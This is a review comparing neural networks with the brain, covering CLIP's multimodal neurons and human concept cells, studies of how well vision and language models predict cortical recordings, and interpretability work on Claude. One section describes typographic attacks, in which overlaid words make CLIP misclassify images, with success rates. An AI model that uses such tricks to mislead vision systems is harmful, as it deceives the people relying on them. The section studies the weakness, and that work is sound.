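f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the activity that image x produces in an earlier layer, and f(g(x)) is the neuron's response to that activity. The weights w come from a simple classifier trained to recognise images of the theme from the earlier layer's activity. The gradient ∇f shows how strongly each part of that activity affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The theme therefore adds to the score only where it also helps to excite the neuron. The resulting images illustrate a neuron's response to text or faces, but they do not show how important each theme normally is, because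 the researchers chose the themes.

To find that out, they sorted images into categories by hand. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images spread evenly over its range of activation, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The person labelling the images could not see how strongly each had activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

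These figures show how many of the images at a given activation level are related to Trump, but not how many images of Trump the neuron misses. Most images produce activations near zero, and a rare category is hard to see among them. In a second test, the researchers therefore searched for photographs of particular people speaking at microphones and compared the neuron's responses to each person.

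The researchers could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons. Another 18% were polysemantic, and 6% remained unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons, not with a separate neuron for each person. The combination for Mike Pence, for example, includes the Trump neuron. CLIP represents emotions in a similar way. For the sentence "I feel bored", the strongest contributions come from neurons for relaxed and grumpy expressions. Which people have their own neuron varies between CLIP models, and Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found one in every model. They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but one for her television series *Friends* responded to her.

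San Francisco is a clearer example of a concept with no neuron of its own. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows the city, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that built CLIP, report that they looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. They also couldn't break the concept down into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". They think the layer represents the city as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form, as superposition would allow.

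### How alike the two kinds of neuron are

CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so it can receive a name only as a picture of text. Its neurons are therefore multimodal in a narrower sense than the Oprah Winfrey cell, which responded to sound. The Halle Berry cell is a closer counterpart because the patient read her name on a screen, so the name was visual there too. CLIP's text encoder does receive the words themselves, but training directly rewards its agreement with the image encoder, so their agreement is expected.

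Spelling still affects how CLIP's image encoder represents a word. Goh and colleagues presented thousands of English words as images, subtracted the average activity, and compared what remained to find which words had the most similar representations. The nearest words to "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". For "France" they included "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Les". One polysemantic neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Researchers could test whether concept cells are better at ignoring spelling by presenting names that look like the one a cell responds to.

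CLIP's image side processes a picture in a single pass, whereas concept cells respond late. In the 2005 recordings, they began responding about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, found that the combined activity of small populations began to rise after about 139 milliseconds in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, and after 147 to 159 milliseconds in the hippocampus and amygdala. Visual signals thus seem to arrive well before most concept cells respond. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute such delays to memory processes that follow perception.

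The two kinds of neuron also differ in function. The patient H.M. lost most of his medial temporal lobes but could still recognise objects, so recognition does not depend on concept cells. In CLIP, classification depends directly on the multimodal neurons. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier that used an average of only three of them per ImageNet category, and its top five guesses included the right answer 56% of the time.

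Both kinds of neuron respond to associated subjects, but the associations have different sources. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a patient's concept cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association from the patient's experience. CLIP's associations come from captions on the internet, and some are prejudices. For example, OpenAI found a neuron for the Middle East that was also associated with terrorism.

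Concept cells can acquire associations quickly, while CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. When patients learned to pair two unrelated subjects, some neurons that had responded to one began to respond to the other. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that in about half of these cases, the new response was as fast as the old one. This suggests that the neuron's tuning had changed, since the response would have been slower if the patient were only being reminded of the first subject. Zimmer (2009) also notes in *the legend of grandmother cells continues* that some neurons in the study of spoken names had acquired their responses very quickly.

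Concept cells appear to be much more selective than CLIP's neurons. The Aniston cell produced almost five spikes on average when she appeared and was nearly silent otherwise. The Trump neuron's activation, measured before the rectifier, falls gradually from Trump to Pence and becomes negative for Martin Luther King Jr. But researchers could search millions of images for ones that excited the Trump neuron weakly, while the patient with the Aniston cell saw only 87 images. A cell that also responded to a few dozen other people would look selective if none of them were in those images. To compare selectivity fairly, researchers could show CLIP the patients' pictures and apply the same response threshold to both.

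### Written labels that mislead CLIP

Because the same neurons respond to objects and to words, writing on an object can make CLIP misclassify it, which OpenAI calls a typographic attack. A handwritten note is often enough. In one case, CLIP correctly classified a picture of a chihuahua with a probability of only 17.5%. When the researchers overlaid the word "pizza" eight times, CLIP classified the picture as pizza with a probability of 83.7%.

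Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by placing eight copies of a short text on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attempt as successful when the network changed its answer to the intended category.

| Text added | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
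| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The last two texts work without naming the category because they excite neurons that the category's score depends on. For example, one finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. In a simplified classifier, the score for "piggy bank" might equal the activity of this neuron, and the score for "dog" the activity of a dog neuron. A photograph of a dog gives 3 for the dog neuron and 0 for the finance neuron. If adding dollar signs raises the finance neuron to 5, the classifier chooses "piggy bank", even though the dog neuron is still at 3.

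People have a milder form of this problem. A label does not make them mistake a chihuahua for a pizza, but in the Stroop effect they name the colour of ink more slowly, and make more mistakes, when the ink spells the name of another colour. CLIP cannot take longer over a difficult case, and its error rate on such pictures was very high.

Multimodal neurons cannot be the whole cause of CLIP's mistakes, because concept cells respond to names as well. The difference probably lies in the other information each system uses. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe mostly leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies. A person who reads "pizza" can therefore think of pizza and still see a dog. CLIP's last convolutional layer contains some neurons that respond to lettering itself, so CLIP has at least part of the information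 needed to tell a word from an object, but it doesn't use that information well when it classifies images.

### Later models and recordings from patients

In 2024 a team at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find multimodal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is a stronger example of multimodality than the Spider-Man neuron in one respect, because words and images enter the model in different forms. However, the feature is a direction spread over many neurons, so it does not correspond to a single cell.

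To compare a network directly with the brain, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, showed the same 500 photographs from 50 categories to patients and to a ResNet trained to recognise objects. They arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map, placing those that produced similar activity in the network's last convolutional layer close together. They marked on the map which photographs excited each of 874 neurons in the patients' amygdala and hippocampus. For 89 neurons, about 10%, these photographs were concentrated in one region of the map.

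A neuron tuned to a region responds only to images inside a limited area, unlike a typical artificial feature. If a feature is a direction, its response keeps rising as an image moves further along it. Only 3.2% of the patients' neurons behaved this way, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. An artificial network could respond to a region by combining several directions in an additional layer, so the closest match to a concept cell may be a combination of CLIP's neurons.

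In their 2026 study, Cao and colleagues built a similar map from recordings in the patients' own ventral temporal cortex, and neurons in the medial temporal lobe again responded to regions of it. They suggest that the brain turns detailed visual descriptions into sparse responses to categories in this way. On this account, some apparent concept cells respond to things that look alike. In the 2025 study, one neuron that preferred chairs also responded to a picture of apples in an indoor scene, which the network had placed among the chairs.

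Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this explanation of concept cells. They criticise one study of such "feature neurons" for showing each picture only once and for counting any response two standard deviations above baseline, which could let in many false positives. They also point out that neurons for single identities responded after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception. People who look alike may also be related in meaning, so a neuron that responds to meaning could appear to respond to looks. The objection about thresholds also applies to some extent to the 2025 study, which required only 1.5 standard deviations for a response to a category, compared with five in 2005. However, the 2025 study used a separate statistical test to find the regions.

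Brain scans add little to this dispute, because each voxel averages over many neurons. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* used features from convolutional networks to predict 20 people's fMRI responses to videos. The average score in the amygdala was 0.05, which was above chance but much lower than the 0.22 in early visual cortex.

Testing human neurons with written names could distinguish between the two explanations. Training a network only to recognise objects would not lead it to place the words "Halle Berry" near her photograph, whereas CLIP's training does. Researchers could use photographs alone to map a neuron's preferred region in each network's representation space, then use each map to predict how the neuron will respond to names. If CLIP's predictions were clearly better, visual similarity could not be the full explanation, and CLIP would have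 predicted something about human neurons that its designers did not build in.

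## How well image networks predict visual cortex

Most of the evidence on shared representations comes from scoring how well a network accounts for the responses of many neurons or voxels at once, rather than from comparing individual neurons, as with CLIP's neurons and concept cells. In the years after 2014, these scores suggested that networks become more similar to the visual cortex as they get better at recognising objects. Researchers now disagree about whether that still holds for the most accurate networks.

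### The first comparisons with IT

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used encoding models to predict how neurons in monkey IT respond to images. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained to recognise objects fitted the neurons significantly better than older, hand-tuned models did. Later work found that the fit improved as networks became more accurate. *STSBench*, a dataset paper that reviews this history, adds that the order of the layers matched that of the visual areas, with early layers predicting V1 and later ones predicting V4 and IT.

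Yamins and colleagues also found that a network trained only to classify objects matched IT better than one trained directly to predict the neurons. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) explain in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this seemed important because it implied that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT. Larger datasets have weakened that argument. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on fMRI responses now rival task-trained ones in several areas of the human visual cortex. The network trained on neurons in 2014 may have had too few recordings to learn from.

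Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA, which compares distances between activity patterns without fitting a regression. Their stimuli were 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, including animals, faces and bodies. They had fMRI responses from people and, for 92 of the pictures, electrode recordings from two monkeys. They tested 37 model representations, including 27 from older or simpler models and the eight layers of AlexNet.

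Their score, Kendall's τ, takes two distances at a time and checks whether the model and the brain agree on which is larger:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

Without ties, a score of 0.24 means agreement in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

| Model | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| The 27 other models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
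| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, adjusted to fit human IT | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The noise ceiling for human IT lay between 0.26 and 0.48, and AlexNet's layer 7 came close to the lower bound. A linear classifier that used layer 7's activity separated pictures of living and non-living things with 96% accuracy, compared with 76% for the 27 models combined. In early visual cortex, AlexNet's best layer scored 0.17, lower than the 0.22 scored by a layer of HMAX, an older model based on the ventral stream.

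The older models mostly failed to reproduce IT's categories. Human and monkey IT both group human and animal faces together despite their different shapes and colours, and both separate living from non-living things. AlexNet captured more of this structure, but not all of it. To close the gap, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained classifiers on its activity to detect living things, faces and bodies, then weighted the classifiers and layers to fit human IT. The weighted combination reached the noise ceiling on pictures left out of the fitting. AlexNet therefore contained the necessary information, but the researchers needed brain data to weight each part correctly.

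The paper's title credits supervised training (training with category labels). However, the paper's comparison could not isolate the effect of labels, because AlexNet was also deeper than most of the unsupervised models and was trained on far more images. Newer networks trained without labels predict visual cortex as well as supervised ones.

### How Brain-Score ranks networks

Brain-Score publicly ranks networks using such comparisons. Anyone can submit a network, and the site tests it on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour. For each brain area, a network's score comes from the layer that best predicts the recorded neurons. Behavioural tests compare the network's responses with those of people or monkeys doing the same task.

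The site averages the results into an overall score. All else being equal, a network that scores 0.6 for IT and 0.4 for behaviour would tie with one that scores 0.4 for IT and 0.6 for behaviour. A network can therefore rank higher overall without matching IT better, so the dispute about accurate networks depends on the scores for separate brain areas.

In an early Brain-Score analysis, networks' accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.92 with how well they predicted IT. The correlation was weaker among the best networks of the time.

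### Accurate networks that match IT less well

In 2023, Linsley and colleagues used the scores of 104 networks from the Brain-Score site and found that the more accurate recent networks were worse at predicting neurons in three sets of IT recordings.

They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording. Two monkeys each saw 14 photographs while electrodes recorded 63 neurons in one animal and 32 in the other. The experimenters showed each photograph many times in different positions, so the neurons' receptive fields fell on a different part of it each time. For each neuron, this produced a map of the parts of the photograph that excited it. The networks had to predict the map for a photograph left out of the fitting.

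The match again worsened as accuracy rose, in both convolutional networks and transformers, with or without training on labels. The maps suggested that this was because the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that usually go with faces.

By 2025 the group had extended the second test to hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy on ImageNet and four exceeded it. Using Brain-Score's data, Linsley and colleagues put the turning point at an accuracy of about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in IT. They argue that larger networks and datasets have led the networks to adopt visual strategies that primates do not use.

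The paper's examples show a lack of progress in predicting IT, rather than the decline its trend lines suggest. A network with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT as well as one with 84.9%, and EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, did as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and the part above human accuracy is based on four networks, too few to place it with much confidence. The neurons in the new recordings came from patches of IT that prefer faces, which may not be typical of the whole area.

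### Scale and saturation

Existing networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show the effect of size alone. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf built more than 600 networks, systematically varying the number of parameters, the number of training images and the amount of computation. The results suggested that the match to the brain can level off, and that it depends more on training data than on parameters.

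In 2026 the group tested these networks on eight sets of recordings. They included electrode data from monkeys, fMRI from people, and two methods that measure brain activity from outside the head: electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, fitted the scores with the formula

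S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is the match to the brain, and X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. E is the plateau that S approaches as X grows. The constants A, λ and α describe how far below the plateau small networks start and how quickly the gap closes. For example, if α were 0.3 and the λ term negligible, ten times as many training images would halve the distance to E, and another tenfold increase would halve it again.

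Scores rose and then levelled off with every recording method, and the plateaus were higher for electrodes and fMRI than for EEG and MEG. Existing networks that the researchers had left out of the fitting followed the same curves. Among networks trained on labelled images, more accurate ones matched the brain better on average, but the gains shrank at the highest accuracies. Gokce and colleagues thus confirm that progress has slowed, but their averages do not show the decline that Linsley's group reported.

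### Architecture and training images

The same study found that architecture matters mainly when training data are scarce. After little training, CORnet-S, a small network that imitates the looping connections of the visual cortex, scored well, while vision transformers scored lower. With more training, the transformers matched CORnet-S, and some surpassed it.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 224 networks predict the human visual cortex. It used groups of networks that differed in one property and were otherwise as similar as possible, and it included 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 comparisons using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Convolutional networks and transformers performed about equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and those trained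 on images with captions. Differences in the training images had the largest effect.

Even careful selection among existing networks leaves some differences uncontrolled. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained from scratch eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, 2026). They varied the network's size, how long it trained and what kind of images it saw, then used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses of eight people and the MEG responses of four.

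Network size had a small but consistent effect. The average fMRI correlation rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, an 11% gain from a roughly fiftyfold increase in size. The gains were largest in frontal areas and small in V1 and V2. A version with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.09 in a separate analysis, so the evidence that size helps comes from the smaller versions. These are raw correlations averaged over many voxels, including ones that responded weakly, and the best voxel reached 0.45.

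Training mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.03 before training and reached half of its final score after about 2% of training. The match to V1 and V2 developed early, and the match to frontal areas took much longer. Brain areas farther from V1 generally needed more training to reach half of their final score, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and training needed.

To test the effect of the training images, Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three resembled the brain more after training, which suggests that some useful features are common to very different images. The network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in every area studied, even V1.

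That last result may have arisen because ordinary photographs resemble what the human brain learned from, or because they resemble the pictures that participants saw in the scanner. A network trained on satellite images may have brain-like features and still represent indoor scenes poorly. Raugel and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the advantage came from the photographs' subjects or from simple properties such as colour and texture, and they suggest showing people other kinds of images.

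### 630 models and four people

In the largest study, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI recordings from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They computed scores for 180 areas of the cortex using a version of CKA with an adjustable kernel size, which determines whether only very similar pictures count as alike or broader resemblances count too.

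Among the language models, the match to the brain correlated at 0.89 with the average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Among the vision networks, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in performance associated with the brain match, which is 79% for language models and 28% for vision networks.

The figure of 0.89 concerns the meaning of images, not how the brain processes language. The people in the scanner looked at photographs and read nothing, while the language models received written captions of the same photographs. A model scores well if it represents two captions as similar whenever the two photographs produce similar brain activity. A caption such as "a giraffe stands on a path" preserves what a photograph shows but discards most of its colours, textures and layout. The 2026 conference abstract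 of *Alignment between Brains and AI* describes the result as "visual-semantic alignment".

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found two routes through the cortex in fMRI responses to scenes, one for layout and surroundings and one for people and animals. Vision networks matched both routes, but language models matched mainly the second. *Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Prince, Alvarez and colleagues, reports that language models also predict macaque brain responses to images. Macaques have no language, so a language model can evidently match visual cortex that does no language processing.

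The difference between 0.89 and 0.53 does not show that language models converge on the brain more strongly, because the two groups of models are not comparable. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and from very poor to good test results, whereas most of the vision networks had accuracies between 60% and 90%. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. More than a third of the language models also belong to one family, Qwen, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

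Model size clearly contributes to both results, because controlling for it substantially weakens the correlations between capability and brain match. In the conference summary *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues report that correlations of 0.54 for language and 0.31 for vision remain. They conclude that brain match goes along with capability, not the number of parameters.

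The data come from four people, each of whom saw thousands of photographs. The models' scores for one person correlated with those for another at 0.97 or higher, so the pattern is unlikely to be one person's peculiarity. However, the tiny p-values describe the sample of models, so they do not show that the pattern holds across people. If it occurred in only half the population, four people chosen at random would all show it about one time in 16. Such variation is improbable in something as basic as the visual cortex, but data from four volunteers cannot show how the match varies with age, experience or culture, or whether it extends to other kinds of pictures.

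Shen's team also followed ten networks through training. The brain match rose before task performance did, and in nine of the ten networks, its past values improved predictions of later performance. Past performance improved predictions of the later brain match in only three. In the 2025 preprint, the team suggested that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to capability, but the 2026 abstract describes them as an early correlate of learning. The later wording is safer because a network may pick up the general statistics of its data first, which would raise the brain match before the test scores without one causing the other.

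### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Recordings | Measure | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | 135 existing networks | Electrodes in IT, two monkeys | Regression on maps within photographs | Match falls |
| Gokce and colleagues | Over 600, varied systematically | Electrodes, fMRI, EEG and MEG | Regression on whole images | Match levels off |
| Raugel and colleagues | Eight versions of DINOv3 | fMRI and MEG | Regression on whole images | Match rises slightly with size |
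| Shen and colleagues | 594 vision networks | fMRI, four people | CKA | Match rises |

Differences in brain areas and recording methods explain part of the disagreement. Linsley's group looked only at IT, whereas Shen's scores came from the whole cortex, including many areas outside the visual system. In Raugel's study, network size helped most in frontal areas. A larger network could therefore score higher on average across the cortex while its IT score stayed the same or fell. An fMRI voxel also averages over so many neurons that it could hide a growing mismatch between the network and what individual neurons respond to most strongly.

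A network that relies on the background may still predict responses to whole photographs well, because certain objects usually appear in certain surroundings. It does worse when tested on maps within a photograph, because it predicts activity in the wrong place. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the decline, however, because Linsley's group also found it in Brain-Score's ordinary recordings.

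The range of accuracy among the models in a study strongly affects the correlation between accuracy and match to IT. If the match rises until a network reaches 70% accuracy and then stays flat, a study that includes many weak networks will find a strong correlation, and one limited to recent networks will find almost none. But range doesn't fully explain the results, because most of Shen's vision networks were probably above 70% and the correlation was still positive. The choice of models also matters. In a collection of existing networks, the most accurate ones tend to have different training data and image sizes, and either difference could lower the match. Gokce and Schrimpf instead varied scale systematically and found that the match plateaued.

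No single study has varied the recording method, the measure and the range of models one at a time, so the cause of the decline in IT is still unknown. The plateau is much better supported than the decline. For universality, this means that learning to recognise objects brings a weak network closer to the visual cortex, but further gains in accuracy bring it little or no closer.

### What the newest models leave unpredicted

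Gokce and colleagues give recent scores for six of their datasets, as correlations divided by the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is also a correlation, squaring a score gives the share of the explainable variance that the model predicts. The table shows each dataset's score under the best of the three fitting methods.

| Recordings | Best score | Explainable variance left unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
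| Electrodes in monkey V1, V4 and IT | 0.846 | About 28% |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.724 | About 48% |
| fMRI, THINGS images | 0.487 | About 76% |
| MEG, THINGS images | 0.453 | About 79% |
| EEG, second THINGS dataset | 0.447 | About 80% |
| EEG, first THINGS dataset | 0.257 | About 93% |

These percentages are approximate, because each score is an average over brain areas and subjects, and squaring an average slightly overstates the share left unexplained. Still, no single percentage describes how much of the visual cortex these networks explain, since the figure ranges from just over a quarter to more than nine-tenths depending on the recordings.

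These gaps don't necessarily conflict with Shen's conference summary, which reports that the best language models reach the noise ceiling in 88% of brain areas. Those models' overall CKA scores were only about 0.2, so many of the areas must have low ceilings, which a model can reach while predicting little.

Part of the gap comes from the fitting rather than from the networks. Gokce and colleagues replaced the usual regression with a method that learns which parts of the image matter and shares what it learns across subjects. In the monkey recordings, this alone cut the unpredicted share from about 36% to 28%. Fitting on more images also improved predictions in every dataset. For the MEG, EEG and THINGS fMRI data, the fitted curves approach a perfect score as the number of images grows, though this extrapolates far beyond the available data. The curves level off at just above 0.9 for the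 monkey recordings and at about 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset, so more images alone would not close those gaps.

Some of the remaining 28% in monkeys may also reflect differences between individual animals, which the noise ceiling does not account for. Comparing monkeys' responses to the same images, as in the NeuroAI Turing Test, would show how much.

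## How well language models predict brain activity

Researchers compare language models with brains much as they do image networks, but using sentences instead of photographs. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict missing words, usually the next one. By the early 2020s, several groups had found that these models predict brain activity during reading and listening, and some concluded that brains also work by predicting words. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic instead compared language models with a theory of how the brain makes information available for thought.

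### From words to brain signals

In the basic experiment, a volunteer reads or hears a text while a scanner or electrodes record brain activity. The researcher runs the same text through a language model and saves one layer's activity at each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding also reflects the preceding words, so "bank" has a different embedding after "river" than after "savings". A second model, called an encoding model, then predicts the brain signal from the embeddings.

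Electrodes also let researchers study timing. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* fits a separate regression for every combination of electrode, layer and delay after the word. It reports that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the order of activity over time in Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe. fMRI could hardly reveal this, because its signal is slow and blends the responses to several words. But a shared order is weaker evidence of similarity than a shared computation would be, since any system that combines words in stages has early and late stages.

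In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) presented 400 isolated sentences to 102 people, recording each person for two hours with fMRI and MEG. They compared many models to estimate separately how much architecture, training and performance contribute to the match with the brain. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) also argued for common principles, using electrical recordings.

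According to *Brain-model neural similarity reveals abstractive summarization performance*, early studies found that transformers such as GPT and BERT predicted activity in language areas up to the noise ceiling, the most that noise in the data allows, and far better than older recurrent networks did. Where the ceiling is low, though, a model can reach it while predicting little of the activity.

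### Prediction or useful features

*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* summarises the early work as showing that a language model's match to brain activity depends mainly on how well the model predicts upcoming words. On this view, learning to predict words is enough to make a model's computations resemble the brain's. This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. Brain recordings also show distinctive electrical signals when a word is unexpected.

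*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that prediction is simply a good way for a model to discover useful features of language. For example, a model has to represent that the subject is plural to continue "the keys that the man holds" correctly with "are". A reader needs the same information to understand the sentence, whether or not the reader's brain predicts the verb. Both explanations imply that better predictors should match the brain better, so finding that correlation doesn't favor either one.

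In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers went beyond correlation by training models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. The altered models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially grammar and meaning. The researchers concluded that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance.

The feature account can also explain this result. Brain activity during reading carries information about grammar and meaning, so training a model to discard whatever predicts that activity would probably remove some of the same information. The experiment therefore suggests that the features that predict brain activity matter for language, but not that the model uses them as the brain does.

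### What a good score can hide

A regression uses anything in the embeddings that improves its predictions, including properties unrelated to meaning. A model's activity can encode each word's position in the sentence, and brain activity may also change steadily over a sentence. Both also differ between long and short sentences. Position and length alone could therefore produce a fairly good score.

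The way researchers divide the data can also inflate the score. Suppose people read passages of four sentences each, and the researchers randomly choose individual sentences to hold back for testing. The third sentence of a passage about volcanoes may end up in the test set while the second and fourth stay in the training set. All three share a topic, and slow drifts in the scanner's signal affect them similarly. The regression can then do well on the third sentence just by identifying which passage it comes from. Researchers can prevent this by holding back whole passages.

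To deal with length and position, a researcher can fit one regression on those properties alone and another that adds the model's embeddings:

contribution of the model = R²(simple properties and model) − R²(simple properties)

Here R² is the share of variance that a regression predicts on held-out data. If the simple properties predict 10%, the model alone predicts 12%, and both together predict 13%, the model adds only 3 percentage points, a quarter of what it predicts alone. This correction can be too strict, because it attributes all the variance that both can predict to the simple properties. For example, if meaning builds up in the brain from word to word, the correction will attribute part of that effect to word position.

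Caucheteux and King's isolated sentences avoid the problem of neighbours on the same topic, though length and position could still play a part.

### Larger models and other brain areas

Larger models still seemed to match brain activity more closely in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin et al., 2024), which used RSA to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings. Similarity also rose with the amount of training data and after alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow instructions and human preferences.

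That trend may not continue in the language network, the group of brain areas dedicated to processing language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes similarities between this network and language models but does not claim a one-to-one match. Models also learn things outside ordinary human language ability, such as predicting where a line of text breaks. As models grow, more of their progress may come from factual knowledge and reasoning, which in people also depend on other brain areas. A model could then keep improving without matching the language network any better.

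Language models can match brain activity even when people are not reading, as in Shen's comparison of captions with brain responses to photographs. That match has to come from what the captions convey, such as which objects are present and how they relate. A match with a vision network cannot provide the same evidence of shared meaning, because the network might succeed through colour or texture. However, the people who write the captions have already picked out what matters in the scene for the language model, whereas a vision network has to do this itself.

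### Global workspace theory

The Anthropic work starts from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. In this theory, specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement work in parallel and mostly in isolation. When information enters a shared workspace, the brain broadcasts it to all the processors, and the person can describe it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

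Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that this workspace consists of neurons with long axons, which are most common in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the temporal areas that handle later stages of processing. After about 250 milliseconds, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off sudden, sustained activity across many areas, a response they call ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only brief, local activity. Not all researchers accept this theory, and there are other theories of conscious access.

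### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a structure with the same functions in Anthropic's Claude models. They experimented only on language models, so they relied on the theory and earlier research for the comparison with the brain.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of one, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. At the end, a matrix W_U turns the list into a score for each token that could come next. The researchers wanted to know what the list in an earlier layer disposes the model to write, either immediately or later. They computed

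J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list in layer ℓ at position t. The derivative measures how much a small change to h(ℓ, t) would alter the final list at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by W_U gives each token its own direction in layer ℓ.

Averaging over many texts is important because, in a single text, a direction might promote the word "eight" only because eight is the answer there. Averaging mostly cancels out such coincidences and leaves a general tendency to produce the word. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and the set of activity patterns made from a few of these directions the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

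### Changing a step in the model's reasoning

In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity unchanged. For example, activity with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" would then have none of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

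On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the step to compute the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "eight".

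To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also represented each hidden step without the lens, by averaging the activity from different prompts that imply that step. They split this average into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they kept the relevant J-space activity fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space.

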